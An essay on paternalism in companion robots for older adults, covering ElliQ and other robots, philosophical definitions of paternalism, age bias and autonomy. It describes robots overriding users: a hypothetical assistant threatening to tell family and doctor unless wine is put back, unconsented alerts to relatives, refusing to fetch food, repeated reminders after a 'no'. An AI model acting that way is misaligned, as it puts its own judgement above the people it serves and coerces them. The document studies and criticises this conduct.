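# Paternalism and human-like appearance in companion robots for older adults

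## Companion robots for older people and what makes them human-like

Companion robots keep older people company, mostly by talking with them. Many also remind them to take medicines, watch for signs of trouble or pass news to relatives. Most are socially assistive robots, which help through conversation and social behaviour more than through physical work. Some have a human-like face and body, while others look like a lamp, a loudspeaker or a seal. Critics worry that a robot acting for someone's own good can end up managing that person's life without being asked to, and researchers disagree about whether a human-like body makes this better or worse.

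Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has lived for about four years with ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Forget Gen Z* (2026) that the robot greets Niemiec in the morning, asks how he slept, tells him the weather and may suggest a workout. It asks him questions during the day, and he uses it to play bingo online with hundreds of other older people. ElliQ can also remind its users to take medicine. Sometimes Niemiec has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

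Other users have experienced more of the robot's monitoring. One woman kept telling ElliQ she felt unwell, and the robot asked whether it could tell her contact person. She went to the emergency room, where doctors treated a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis, according to the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. Robots can also comment on a person's inactivity. In *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) put 13 people aged 60 to 70 in a simulated smart home and had devices speak scripted lines to them. In one scene, set on a lazy Sunday afternoon, the device remarks unasked on how little the person has been doing. In another, it brings up how often they go to the toilet.

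A day like this combines company (the greeting, the bingo), prompting (the medicine, the workout) and monitoring (sleep, activity, the message to a contact person). ElliQ has no arms, so it can't give physical help. Lifting, feeding and bathing are jobs for what engineers call service robots, and *Robots for Elderly Care* describes machines for all three. The labels vary, though, and *Older adults' communication with an interactive humanoid robot* counts both service robots and companion robots as socially assistive.

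Companionship and monitoring are hard to separate in practice. "How did you sleep?" is small talk, but the answer is also health data. Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), in *Negotiating independence*, relay its maker's claim that ElliQ can chat with someone about a trip to the market and use the answers to score how independently that person manages daily tasks. The robot can then share the score with care providers or with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. It also tracks changes in sleep, mood and activity and can alert family members and clinicians. The company promises to share data only with the user's specific permission, but someone who wanted companionship may still end up being monitored.

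### The main forms, and what people can get in 2026

The simplest companion robots are a voice with hardly any body. *Robin*, a program built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind modern chatbots), runs on Amazon's Echo Dot speakers in the flats of an assisted-living community. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes this early trial, whose designers want *Robin* to start conversations as well as answer commands.

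ElliQ is a tabletop device with a lamp-like shape and a swivelling head, next to a touch screen. Its makers deliberately gave it no face, as Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues explain in *Building a companion* (2026). Robotic pets came before ElliQ. PARO, a baby seal, and the Joy for All cats and dogs resemble soft toys, and their designers meant them to calm people with dementia. Childlike dolls are a separate type, the best known being Hyodol, a talking doll used in South Korea. Adult-like humanoids look the most human. Nadine, for example, has the face, hair and skin of a woman.

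Many humanoids are much less realistic than Nadine. *Application of Social Robots in Healthcare* classes a robot as humanoid even if its face is only drawn on a screen, and treats arms and legs as optional. Pepper, which has a stylised head and body, is one of these less realistic humanoids. In *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots*, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe Pepper starting conversations with older users, reminding them to take medicines and helping with simple daily activities.

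Few of these forms have reached ordinary American homes. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that for many older adults, the closest thing to a care robot, apart from a robotic vacuum cleaner, is still a speaker with a voice assistant such as Alexa. ElliQ starts at $40 a month plus a $250 joining fee, and public agencies in several states, including New York and Florida, give it to older people free. Washington State began paying for it through Medicaid in 2026. In October, the University of Texas Medical Branch was still recruiting older people for a study of how ElliQ might help them manage their health at home (UTMB, 2026). A retirement community in Cleveland has Ruyi, a robot about three feet tall that is meant to help residents with things like the thermostat and keep caregivers informed. A New Hampshire couple are trying out a wheeled robot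 that people have compared to a coat rack.

According to ABC News, humanoids remain far from useful in most homes, and one that tripped could injure a person with limited mobility. As a result, hardly any older person has lived for years with an adult-like humanoid, and most of what researchers know about reactions to one has to come from pictures, simulations and short meetings.

### What language models changed

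Earlier companion robots followed scripts or listened for keywords. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) compared keyword rules with a language model in a care-facility robot. The researchers gave each version nine spoken instructions, ten times each, and counted a success only if the robot chose the right action and physically carried it out. The robot succeeded in 84 of 90 trials with the language model and 44 of 90 with keyword rules. Both versions handled explicit commands well, but when someone said "I'm thirsty", the language model inferred that the person wanted something fetched, while the keyword version failed every time.

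A robot that can take "I'm thirsty" as a request is easier to live with, but it also acts on its own interpretation of what somebody wants. Once it can do that, it does not need to wait for anyone to speak. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same shift from robots that carry out orders to robots that start an interaction because of what they infer from the situation. The review also reports that people like being able to make broad adjustments to a robot, but that very fine-grained control can make it seem less like an intelligent social partner. A designer who wants a convincing companion therefore has some reason to give the user fewer controls.

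Even one company has not settled how often its robot should speak up. Skuler told Oitzman and Demaitre that the best health providers pride themselves on contacting patients once a month, and added, "We do it 45 times a day." In its code of ethics, which Berlinger and colleagues print in full, the company promises to limit how often the robot initiates contact each day but does not give a number.

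Older adults seem to want companion robots to take some initiative. According to *Interactive Communication* (2025), a review of research on conversation, they expect robots that use language models to engage them actively, adapt to them, show empathy and protect their privacy. The review adds that a robot can say the right thing and still feel socially wrong if its voice, face, timing or gaze does not fit the moment.

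### Human-likeness is more than one thing

The Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT) scores 251 robots out of 100 for how human-like they look overall. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) gives three of its scores: 9.85 for Toyota's Human Support Robot, 45.92 for the small humanoid Nao and 96.95 for Nadine. Two robots can get similar scores for quite different reasons. The psychologist Bertram Malle has argued, as Robohub's *What people see in a robot* (2018) summarises, that appearance varies along three dimensions, which are the body and its limbs, facial features, and surface features such as skin, eyelashes and signs of gender.

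ABOT's scores are also based on still images, which show a robot's face and body but not whether it has a human-sounding voice, where it looks while you talk, or whether it comes towards you or speaks first. ElliQ would look barely human in a photograph, yet it talks, turns its head and lights up when its owner walks in. The chief strategy officer of the company that makes ElliQ compares this to a pet noticing that someone has entered the room.

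Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, tried to sort such features by strength. They call a feature primary if it can trigger a social response without help from any other. Their main examples are a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape. Size, choice of words, movement and a mechanical voice are secondary, because these work only sometimes. Some of the studies behind this ranking matter for older people:

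- **Face.** Adding a face to a computer agent can make people find it more trustworthy and more persuasive.
- **Body.** The more human a robot looks, the more people credit it with intentions. In one experiment people also felt less responsible for a task when they shared it with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one.
- **Movement.** Random motion does little. A robot that gave way to people in a hallway felt more like a social presence than one that did not.
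- **Size.** People let a short robot come closer than a tall one at first, but the difference faded over three weeks of repeated trials.

The finding about responsibility is the most worrying here. If it carried over to health, a person might leave more decisions to a robot because of how it looks. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain, since the experiment involved a shared task and not anyone's medicines.

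Lombard and Xu treat responsiveness as something people infer from a combination of cues, such as nodding, eye contact and well-timed replies. They do not list speaking first as a separate cue, but it deserves separate attention in a robot that reminds and advises, because it determines whether help comes when the person asks for it or when the robot judges that they need it.

Pemberton and colleagues compared four devices: a voice with no visible body, an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat, and a humanoid with a face and gestures. All four could do the same things and spoke unprompted in the same kinds of situation, so the different roles people gave them (tool, pet, carer or warden) cannot come from differences in capability. It is harder to tell from this design which part of the body mattered. The cat and the humanoid came in from the hallway when called, while the voice and the speaker stayed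 put, so the study did not vary having a body separately from moving towards the person.

### Responding socially to a machine

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something that is not human. It can happen without a human shape, as when people call Alexa "she" because of its name and voice. Ethicists disagree about whether to discourage it. Nyholm, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe one camp that sees it as a mistake that can lead to deception, and another that finds it useful, or even fitting, to treat some robots this way.

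In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues made a related but stronger claim, known as "computers are social actors", that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* traces much of today's thinking about social robots to this work.

The best-known experiment was about politeness. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. In 1994, Nass's team had students take a lesson and a test on a computer, which then praised its own teaching. A third of the students rated the lesson on that same computer, a third on an identical one in another room and a third on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings than those who used the other one (5.6 against 4.5), as if they were being polite to the computer that had taught them.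 Each group had only ten students.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, leaving out the paper version. She found no difference between the two computer groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects the effect depends on novelty and fades once a technology becomes ordinary.

The idea may still hold for companion robots despite the replication. The computer in that study had no voice, showed no face and never called itself "I", whereas a companion robot usually has at least one of the features that Lombard and Xu consider sufficient. The participants were also young, about 23 on average. But if Heyselaar is right about novelty, results from a first meeting with a robot may be a poor guide to the third year of living with one. Niemiec had the opposite experience. He felt "like a dummy" talking to ElliQ at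 first, but later felt that it was like having somebody living with him. His account is a reason to run long studies, but it can't replace them because he is one satisfied user in a news story.

If people respond socially even to machines they know are machines, telling them that a companion is a robot has limits as a safeguard. Intuition Robotics has ElliQ remind users that it is a robot. The reminder should keep them from believing otherwise, but it may not make them any less reluctant to ignore ElliQ when it kindly asks whether they took their pills.

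### Who has a say

The older person lives with the robot, but other people also have interests in it. Relatives may pay for it, suggest goals and receive its alerts. A robot that gives reminders and monitors the person can take over some of paid carers' work, or add to it by raising false alarms. Care homes and other institutions decide whether to allow the robot in, and public agencies increasingly decide who gets one free. The maker decides in advance what the robot may initiate, refuse or report.

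These parties can want different things. ElliQ's developers discussed whether a caregiver who had paid for the robot should have a claim on the data it records, and decided that the user should control it. If a relative suggests a goal, the user must agree before ElliQ will promote it. It is less clear whether this also applies to clinicians. Oitzman and Demaitre report that clinicians' goals need the user's consent too, while Berlinger and colleagues write that once a user has connected the robot to health professionals, those professionals set some of the goals, such as medication instructions. *Building a companion* has two authors who work for the company, including Skuler, so it is better evidence of the rules the company intends than of what happens in people's homes. Some questions have no agreed answer yet, including what should happen to the robot, and the secrets it holds, when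 its owner dies, which Sweatman raises in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (2026).

The maker's power is easiest to see when it overrules the user. ElliQ cannot access its owner's financial data, even when the owner asks it to. This may well be a sensible protection against fraud, but the company made that decision in advance for adults it has never met, partly for their own good. When is a robot's help paternalistic? And do people respond differently to the same reminder or refusal when the robot looks like a lamp or a cat, or has a human face?

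## When help from a robot counts as paternalism

People mostly use "paternalistic" as a complaint, but philosophers have tried to pin down what it describes. Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by failing to do it, when:

1. the act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy (roughly, their ability to make and act on their own decisions);
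2. the other person hasn't consented to it; and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests or values.

All three conditions have unclear cases. Force, lies and conditions attached to a choice clearly interfere with someone. Dworkin is less sure about a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband she fears may kill himself, because the option she removes depended on her property. Lack of consent differs from refusal, since a person who does not know what is happening has neither agreed nor objected. Dworkin concedes that the word "only" may be too strict. A son who wants a robot to watch over his mother may be thinking of both her safety and his own sleep.

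Dworkin prefers to keep moral judgement out of the definition of paternalism if possible, so that people can agree that a seatbelt law is paternalistic and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

Other philosophers think this misses what people object to. Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, does not require interference. On her account, A acts paternalistically towards B when A substitutes A's judgement or agency for B's, on a matter that concerns B's interests or is properly B's to control, because A thinks A's judgement or agency is in some respect better. Omissions can count, and A doesn't have to be acting for B's good. For example, a guest who quietly redoes the host's seating plan because they think the host is bad at seating plans could be acting paternalistically.

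Jonathan Quong considers an act paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's life and is motivated by the belief that they can't be relied on to manage the matter well themselves. Sládeček, discussing Quong's view, gives the example of a parent who wants a child to eat healthy food. The parent can force the child, offer a reward or stop buying junk food. All of these are paternalistic because the parent believes the child can't yet reason well enough to decide. Quong argues that acting on such a belief about a competent adult demeans them.

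This approach has critics, including Fox (2019), who objects to defining paternalistic acts by a negative judgement about the person. The sleeping pills case gives one reason to doubt the approach. The wife might respect her husband's judgement on nearly everything and simply want him alive, and it would be odd if these attitudes settled whether hiding the pills was paternalistic.

### Soft and hard paternalism

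Dworkin borrows an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, the soft paternalist would let him go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him.

Whether persisting with a medicine reminder is soft or hard paternalism depends on why the person said no. Suppose a woman declines a tablet because she thinks she took it at breakfast, but the dispenser shows that she didn't. Telling her so is at most soft paternalism. If she declines because the tablet makes her dizzy and she is about to go out, continuing to press her is hard paternalism.

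Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. Someone who wants to stay well but doesn't know that her tablets react badly with alcohol is mistaken about a fact. Only what Dworkin calls a strong paternalist would overrule someone who has made no such mistake and would rather have the wine than a few extra months. A robot with a good medical database can be very useful for correcting factual mistakes, but the database can't settle how much an evening glass of wine is worth to the person drinking it.

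Different terms may also apply when someone can't make the decision at hand. Groll reports that Shiffrin would not call it paternalistic to treat a child, or an adult who lacks competence, as someone who needs decisions made for them. Many others would call this soft paternalism and usually see little wrong with it. On either view, much depends on whether the person can make this decision today, and a robot may have only a short spoken answer to judge that by.

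### Six cases

In all six cases below, assume that the older person is a competent adult who understands the risks.

| What happens | Dworkin's conditions | Shiffrin's and Quong's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gives a medicine reminder that the person asked for | Not paternalistic | Not paternalistic |
| It repeats the reminder after a clear "no" | Usually not, since every option stays open | Yes, if the reason is that "no" looks like a bad decision |
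| It advises the person to put the wine back | Not for advice alone, but yes if it adds a threat | Unclear for Shiffrin; yes for Quong if the advice reflects doubt about the person's ability to decide |
| It reports to a son without permission | Yes, if the parent's good is the only reason | Yes for Shiffrin, even if the son's peace of mind is part of the reason |
| It refuses to fetch food on health grounds | Disputed | Yes |
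| Relatives install the robot against the person's wishes | Yes, if they do it only for the person's good | Yes |

**The requested reminder** is harmless on any of these accounts because the robot is carrying out the person's own decision. The main complication is that permission can expire. A request in March for reminders during a course of antibiotics doesn't cover vitamin tablets in October. If a daughter set up the reminders through an app, her mother hasn't requested them.

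Accounts of paternalism differ on whether repeated reminders count. Dworkin thinks a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a second reminder seems much the same. Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" famous with Richard Thaler, counts reminders and warnings among them. Nudges steer choices without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much, and Sunstein and Thaler describe nudging people for their own good as a form of paternalism. Dworkin replies that on such a loose definition you could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" and lose almost nothing. Still, if a robot asks every five minutes until its owner gives in, refusing becomes harder, and at some point the robot would seem to meet even Dworkin's interference condition, though designers can't tell from his definition where that point is.

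On Shiffrin's account the problem can start much earlier. The first reminder gives the woman information. Once she has heard it and answered, a second reminder adds nothing new, so the likeliest reason for it is that somebody decided in advance that "no" would be the wrong answer. The repetition could also be innocent, either because she asked the robot to be persistent or because it misheard her, which is an engineering fault and involves no judgement about her.

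*Paternalistic AI*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary of a 2024 paper by Voinea, Wangmo and Vică, describes someone who pours a glass of wine after a stressful day. Their digital assistant sends a message to their smartwatch, reminding them that they have had wine on previous days, that it is bad for them and that it may affect their life insurance. It tells them to put the wine back and go to bed, or it will notify their family and doctor.

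On Dworkin's account, the threat makes the message an interference, because drinking the wine now comes with a penalty. Without the threat, the message is only advice. It is unclear whether the advice alone is paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, since the person still decides and arguably nobody has replaced their judgement. Quong's test is easier to meet, because the advice alone is paternalistic if whoever designed the message thinks that people of this age can't be trusted with alcohol.

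The message also mentions insurance. If it exists to save an insurer money, it doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition, and it is self-interest presented as care. That could be worse than paternalism, but it's a different complaint.

When a robot reports a parent's fall to her son, she can still do everything she could do before, but she loses control over who knows about her health. It seems fair to count that as a loss of autonomy. It is harder to say whether the report meets Dworkin's condition on motive, because such reports also reassure the son and may protect the company from blame, so the parent's good is rarely the only reason for them. Shiffrin's account doesn't require it to be. On her account, the report is paternalistic because it was up to the parent to decide who would hear about her fall, and someone else decided because they thought they knew better.

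**Refusing to fetch food** resembles two cases in Groll's paper. Fatima loves loud concerts, and her doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from going to a show. In the second, she would have to take Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Groll expects many people to find both acts paternalistic, even though Fatima doesn't seem entitled to use Rob's car.

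If a woman who can't walk to the kitchen bought a robot to do the walking for her, its refusal to bring her cake is much closer to hiding her keys than to Rob hiding his own. Rob and the robot both only withhold help, but Rob has a claim to his car and might want it that evening, while the robot has no plans of its own. The comparison is less clear when a public agency owns the robot and lends it to her.

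Ownership matters less to Shiffrin, whose definition covers omissions, and Groll also objects to both of Rob's acts. Groll argues that a competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts purely for her own good, unless she authorises others to do so. Presents and surprise parties are acceptable on this view because the people who give them can normally assume they are welcome. A robot's maker could assume the same permission for a warning about a hot stove, but that assumption would be much harder to justify after the owner has asked for the cake twice.

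Installing a robot against someone's wishes is paternalistic on every account, even before the robot has said anything, at least if relatives do it for the person's own good.

The accounts differ most over reminders and advice, which make up much of what today's companion robots do. If Dworkin is right, most of what a robot says isn't paternalistic, even when it is annoying, and critics should focus on monitoring, threats and reports. If Shiffrin or Quong is closer to the truth, ordinary conversation can be paternalistic too.

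### Why manner and appearance might matter

If a robot with a face replaces a lamp-shaped one and everything else stays the same, the person has the same options and has consented to the same things, and the robot serves the same purpose. Under Dworkin's conditions, the face shouldn't change whether the robot's help counts as paternalism, unless it makes it harder for the person to say no.

How someone helps matters more in accounts based on judgement, since tone and persistence are evidence of what the helper thinks of you. In *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), Cornell goes further, arguing that neither coercion nor motive explains what is wrong with paternalism, partly because the more coercive of two measures can be the less objectionable. He argues that a paternalistic act is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the actor knows better and that the other person can't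 judge well for herself.

If that's correct, a reminder's wording can help make it paternalistic. "Your eight o'clock tablets are due" and "Have we been good and taken our tablets?" leave a person equally free to ignore them, but the second is insulting, and more so in front of visitors.

The robot's appearance could matter for the same reason, though this is more speculative. Someone may hear "you've been sitting for a long time" as a timed reminder if it comes from a loudspeaker, but as an opinion if it comes from something with eyes that has just turned to look at them. This fits Lombard and Xu's point that people credit more human-looking robots with more intentions, since people usually feel insulted by a remark only if they think someone intended it. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Responsible Personalisation* that movement, gaze and posture can make a robot's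 personalised behaviour more authoritative than similar behaviour from software without a body.

The studies they review had mixed results, however. In healthcare settings, people followed instructions more readily from a physical robot than from a tablet. Two other studies found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a virtual version of it, or between a robot and a smart speaker. These studies also compare having a body with not having one, so they can't show what a more human body would add.

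Cornell's theory is less convincing when people don't know what the robot is doing. A robot could charm a woman all day and report on her to her son every night, and she would feel no insult because she didn't know about the reports. Cornell could answer that the reports express a low opinion of her whether or not she finds out, but Dworkin's consent condition covers the case more simply, since she never agreed to them. A low score for perceived paternalism is therefore weak evidence that a companion robot respects its users. Users might overlook more paternalism from a robot with a pleasant manner. A high score can mislead too, since someone can feel nagged by a reminder she set herself.

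Interfering can also be more respectful than holding back. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* argues that making decisions for people with severe or profound lifelong cognitive disabilities often expresses more respect for them than insisting on supported decision-making, in which others help the person reach their own decision. Saying nothing when a competent adult is about to do something very reckless can also look like indifference. A robot that notices its owner reaching for a second dose and stays quiet to avoid seeming bossy has not obviously treated her better than one that speaks up.

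### Who is the paternalist?

Read strictly, Dworkin's and Shiffrin's definitions of paternalism can't apply to a robot without a mind, however it behaves, because both require the paternalist to have certain mental states. Dworkin's paternalist must believe that the act will help, and Shiffrin's must regard her own judgement as superior.

Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) argue in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* that robots can carry out paternalistic actions even though they can't form the intentions behind human paternalism. They call this "robot-mediated paternalism", which happens when a robot is involved in an action intended to benefit a user who either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. They prefer this term to "robot paternalism" because they think people should judge the robot's behaviour together with the human design process that produced it.

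On their poster for the same work, Ghosh and colleagues separate the goal from the method. A user might object to a robot promoting healthy eating at all. Or she might welcome the goal but object to the method, for instance if the robot removes unhealthy food from her kitchen when she would have been happy with a few recipes.

Their definition catches covert influence well, but it's very broad. A robot that dims the lights in the evening to help its owner sleep, without explaining why, would count as paternalistic. Groll's idea of implied permission would narrow the definition by excluding benefits that a person would obviously welcome.

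There are at least three kinds of people who might be responsible:

- **The designer** decides in advance what the robot will refuse or repeat, as ElliQ's makers did when they blocked access to financial data.
- **The buyer** may bring a robot into a home where nobody asked for one.
- **The operator**, such as a clinician or a care-home manager, may set its goals or decide who receives its alerts.

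Responsibility is hard to assign when several people each do a small part. Suppose the maker adds an alert feature because customers asked for it, a son turns it on for his mother because it was recommended during setup, and a nurse reads the alerts because that's her job. Perhaps none of them thought that the mother can't look after herself. On Quong's account, it is then hard to call any of them a paternalist, even though their choices still affect her.

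Cornell's account applies more easily to robots, since it doesn't depend on intention. A sign in an office kitchen that reads "Did you remember to wash up?" can be condescending even if the manager copied it from a template. The comparison fits less well when a companion robot uses a language model, because there may be no template and no person who wrote the sentence. The maker chose the goal, such as getting people to take their medicine, and the model produced the words.

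Andriella and colleagues describe robots that build a "user model", a running profile of someone's preferences, habits and abilities. This profile can work rather like a low opinion of the user, because it can overestimate how vulnerable the person is or underestimate how competent they are. The robot may then offer fewer options, or do things the person could have done unaided. If a stored estimate that a user will probably forget outweighs what she has just said, the robot is replacing her judgement with another, and it makes little difference to her whether that estimate counts as a belief.

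That is a good reason to call a robot's behaviour paternalistic, but not to blame the robot, which can't answer for its settings or decide to change them. It is more useful to ask who could have made it stop at the first "no". If there is no setting for this, or the owner can't find it, much of the responsibility lies with the maker.

### Do robots inherit assumptions about age?

Voinea, Wangmo and Vică explain how a system could become paternalistic without anyone setting out to control older people. In their story, a thirty-year-old soaks in the bath for half an hour. Alarms go off and the phone rings because sensors have alerted the family to the unusually long stay in the bathroom. Most readers will find this absurd, and the authors then ask what changes if the person is eighty.

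Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Common stereotypes present older people as warm and likeable, but also as incompetent, forgetful and fragile.
2. This mixture arouses pity and a wish to help, which lead people to behave paternalistically towards them.
3. The same biases get into AI for aged care, through what designers believe and through the data that the systems process.
4. Systems with these biases built in monitor and restrict older people for their own good.

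They conclude only that AI systems for aged care can be paternalistic towards older adults, so the premises don't need to hold for every product.

One objection to the first premise is that some of the "stereotype" is statistically accurate. Older people do fall more often, and a fall in the bath can kill. An alarm that makes no sense for a healthy thirty-year-old might be sensible for someone of eighty, so the comparison in the story proves less than it seems to. A fairer comparison would keep the risk the same and change only the age. A thirty-year-old with epilepsy, for example, also faces a real danger in the bath, but most people would expect his family to ask him before installing an alarm there. If the family wouldn't think of asking his grandmother, the difference in risk can't explain why, and the suspicion of ageism looks much better founded.

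As for the second premise, companies may not be making product decisions out of pity. They add alerts because worried relatives will pay for them. The authors could answer that the relatives' worries draw on the same stereotypes, so a company that sells to those worries builds the stereotypes into its product. This is plausible, but it calls for a different remedy, because training engineers to think differently about old age won't do much if the paying customer still wants the alerts.

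The third premise contains two claims, one about designers and one about data. The claim about designers has some support. The University of Sydney's *Can AI address the social health crisis in aged care?* (2025) reports researcher Barbara Barbosa Neves's warning that AI promoted as a cure for loneliness in aged care may reinforce ageist stereotypes. Jang, Carrington and Begel's *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) analysed 90 papers published between 2011 and 2025 and found that assistive technology in general mostly pursues independence, while disabled people's experiences show that many of them value interdependence, or relying on one another.

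Neither finding shows that a particular robot is based on an ageist assumption, and some makers take precautions. ElliQ's developers, for example, require the user to agree before the robot promotes a relative's goal. But a product's purpose can rest on an ageist assumption even if its details are designed with care. A team could consult older people about every reminder and never ask whether they wanted reminders at all. Jang and colleagues' finding illustrates how a whole field can settle on a goal that its users only partly share.

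Andriella and colleagues explain why a robot might keep its assumptions about its owner's age group even as it learns about her. At first it has almost no data about her, so it may rely on generalisations. It can then give more weight to behaviour that fits them than to behaviour that doesn't. She also adjusts to how it treats her. If it offers her only two choices for lunch because it predicts that more would confuse her, she will pick one of the two, and the robot will record another success. Its predictions get better, so its own performance measures won't reveal the problem.

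For robots in older people's homes, that mechanism is still mostly a prediction, though it is plausible and similar loops are familiar from recommendation systems. Andriella and colleagues base their analysis on the literature and on workshops, including debates among sixteen experts, rather than on measurements of how a household robot's model of its owner changes over the years.

The fourth premise links bias to paternalism, but either can occur without the other. A robot that shouts at everyone over 70 relies on a stereotype about hearing, but this is irritating rather than paternalistic. A robot can also be paternalistic without being biased, for example if it accurately estimates a woman's risk of falling and then reports it to her family against her wishes. Both points are consistent with the argument, which claims only that bias is one cause of paternalism. But the second means that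 fairer data will not be enough to prevent paternalism, because a robot with better data can still act without the person's permission.

### María and Matthew

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a story. María, an older woman who lives alone, has had a stroke that affected her memory, vision and balance, among other things. She is at risk of another. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and worries about her, but she refuses visits from a nurse and won't move into assisted living. He offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea, thinks the robot is unnecessary and insists she can take care of herself.

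Ghosh and colleagues argue that if Matthew imposes the robot, its mere presence is paternalistic. Each alert it sends without her consent is paternalistic too. They are particularly concerned with what they call ableist paternalism, which rests on the assumption that disabled people need help or supervision just because they are disabled. Matthew has a better reason, since a second stroke could kill her. But he could ask himself whether he would push as hard if she faced the same danger without visible balance problems.

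The authors propose looking for the problem at three levels:

- **Structural factors** are prejudices about disability and differences in power between the people involved. Matthew may be the paying customer, and a clinician's opinion may carry more weight than María's.
- **Design processes** run from the first idea through development and deployment to the robot's eventual withdrawal. Somewhere along the way, people decide what counts as a benefit and how the robot will deliver it.
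- **Interaction tensions** arise once the robot is in use, when it nudges, persuades or physically gets in someone's way. A robotic wheelchair that overrides its user's steering is one of their more forceful examples.

Each level shapes the next. If the company sees Matthew as its customer, its designers will probably send alerts straight to him. They could instead have the robot ask María whether she is all right, and contact him only if she doesn't answer. Someone has already made that choice by the time she is arguing with the robot in her living room, so a politer robot would improve the arguments without changing when Matthew is contacted.

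Andriella and colleagues (2026) give a reason why the people running such a robot might not notice this. If a company measures success by engagement or compliance, its numbers will improve when María stops arguing with the reminders, even if she has only given up. Andriella and colleagues recommend measuring autonomy, confidence and the skills people keep over time. They also warn that when the arrangement ends, someone who has come to leave decisions to a robot may suddenly have to manage without it.

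Paternalism can start before anyone designs a robot. Ghosh and colleagues use Liz Jackson's phrase "disability dongle" for a high-tech device that non-disabled people think disabled people need. Their example is the stair-climbing wheelchair, which is impressive but impractical and does nothing about buildings without ramps. A monitoring robot could be the same sort of thing for María if she would rather have a neighbour with a spare key.

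Ghosh and colleagues say that to avoid paternalism, María and her son, Matthew, need to decide together about the robot and what it does. But if María understands the danger, it's not clear why Matthew should get half the say over a device in her home. One answer is that he has decisions of his own to make, such as how often to visit and whether he can be the person she calls at night, and they can negotiate over those without giving him a vote on the robot. María's memory problems would justify checking, as in Mill's bridge example, that she understands and remembers what the doctors told her about a second stroke, but they don't show that she has misunderstood or forgotten it. Ghosh and colleagues allow that good care sometimes means overriding a decision, and mention people with dementia whose carers step in for safety, but they don't say whether María's case is one of these.

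They propose a checklist of questions for designers at each level rather than a general rule. The questions are meant to bring out the reasons and conflicts behind each decision. This should help a team that is ignoring its users without realizing it, but it would do less to restrain one that knows and thinks it is right, since that team could fill in the checklist and send the alerts anyway.

The authors also consider a robot that María accepts freely but that later behaves paternalistically. Agreeing to have a robot in the house surely isn't agreeing to everything it might do. She may come to like the conversation and still hate the messages to Matthew. If she can stop the messages only by sending the robot back, her consent to them isn't worth very much.

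## What autonomy means for an older person who needs support

Objections to paternalism usually appeal to autonomy, but people use that word for several different things, and a robot can be good for one of them and bad for another.

Take Joan, who is 81 and cooked every day for most of her life. Arthritis has weakened her hands and she can't stand for long, so she can no longer make a meal on her own. Her mind is fine. She might have one of three robots in her kitchen:

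- **The cook** makes whatever she asks for.
- **The coach** gets her to do as much of the cooking as she can and helps only when she is stuck.
- **The switchable cook** behaves exactly like the cook, but her daughter, Claire, has an app that can make it refuse certain dishes. Claire has never used it.

ElliQ and similar robots have no arms, so both robot cooks are hypothetical for now. A robot coach would need little more than a camera and a voice.

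### Independence, decisions and relationships

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) define independence as being able to carry out your goals without anyone else's permission, help or resources. Someone who freely chooses a life at sea makes an autonomous choice, but he isn't independent, because he needs a shipping company to hire him. Joan is in the same position when she decides on fish pie and a neighbour makes it. The robot cook frees her from relying on the neighbour, but if she rents it, she relies on a company instead. The coach may do more for her independence in the long run if she regains some of her skill.

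Decisional autonomy is the ability and freedom to make your own choices without coercion, and executional autonomy is the ability and freedom to carry them out. The bioethicist Bart Collopy drew this distinction in 1988, as *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (Li, 2022) explains. The cook fits the distinction well because Joan decides and the robot does the work. With the coach, it matters who chose it. Its prompting serves Joan's own decision if she wants to cook again, but it gets in her way if a clinic picked it and she just wants dinner.

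What cooking means to Joan also matters. She might think of it as a chore she is glad to be rid of, or as the thing she was always good at. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* makes a similar point about lifting, which one person may see as a mechanical task and another as a moment of contact with a carer. The paper recommends leaving the choice to the older person when both descriptions are reasonable.

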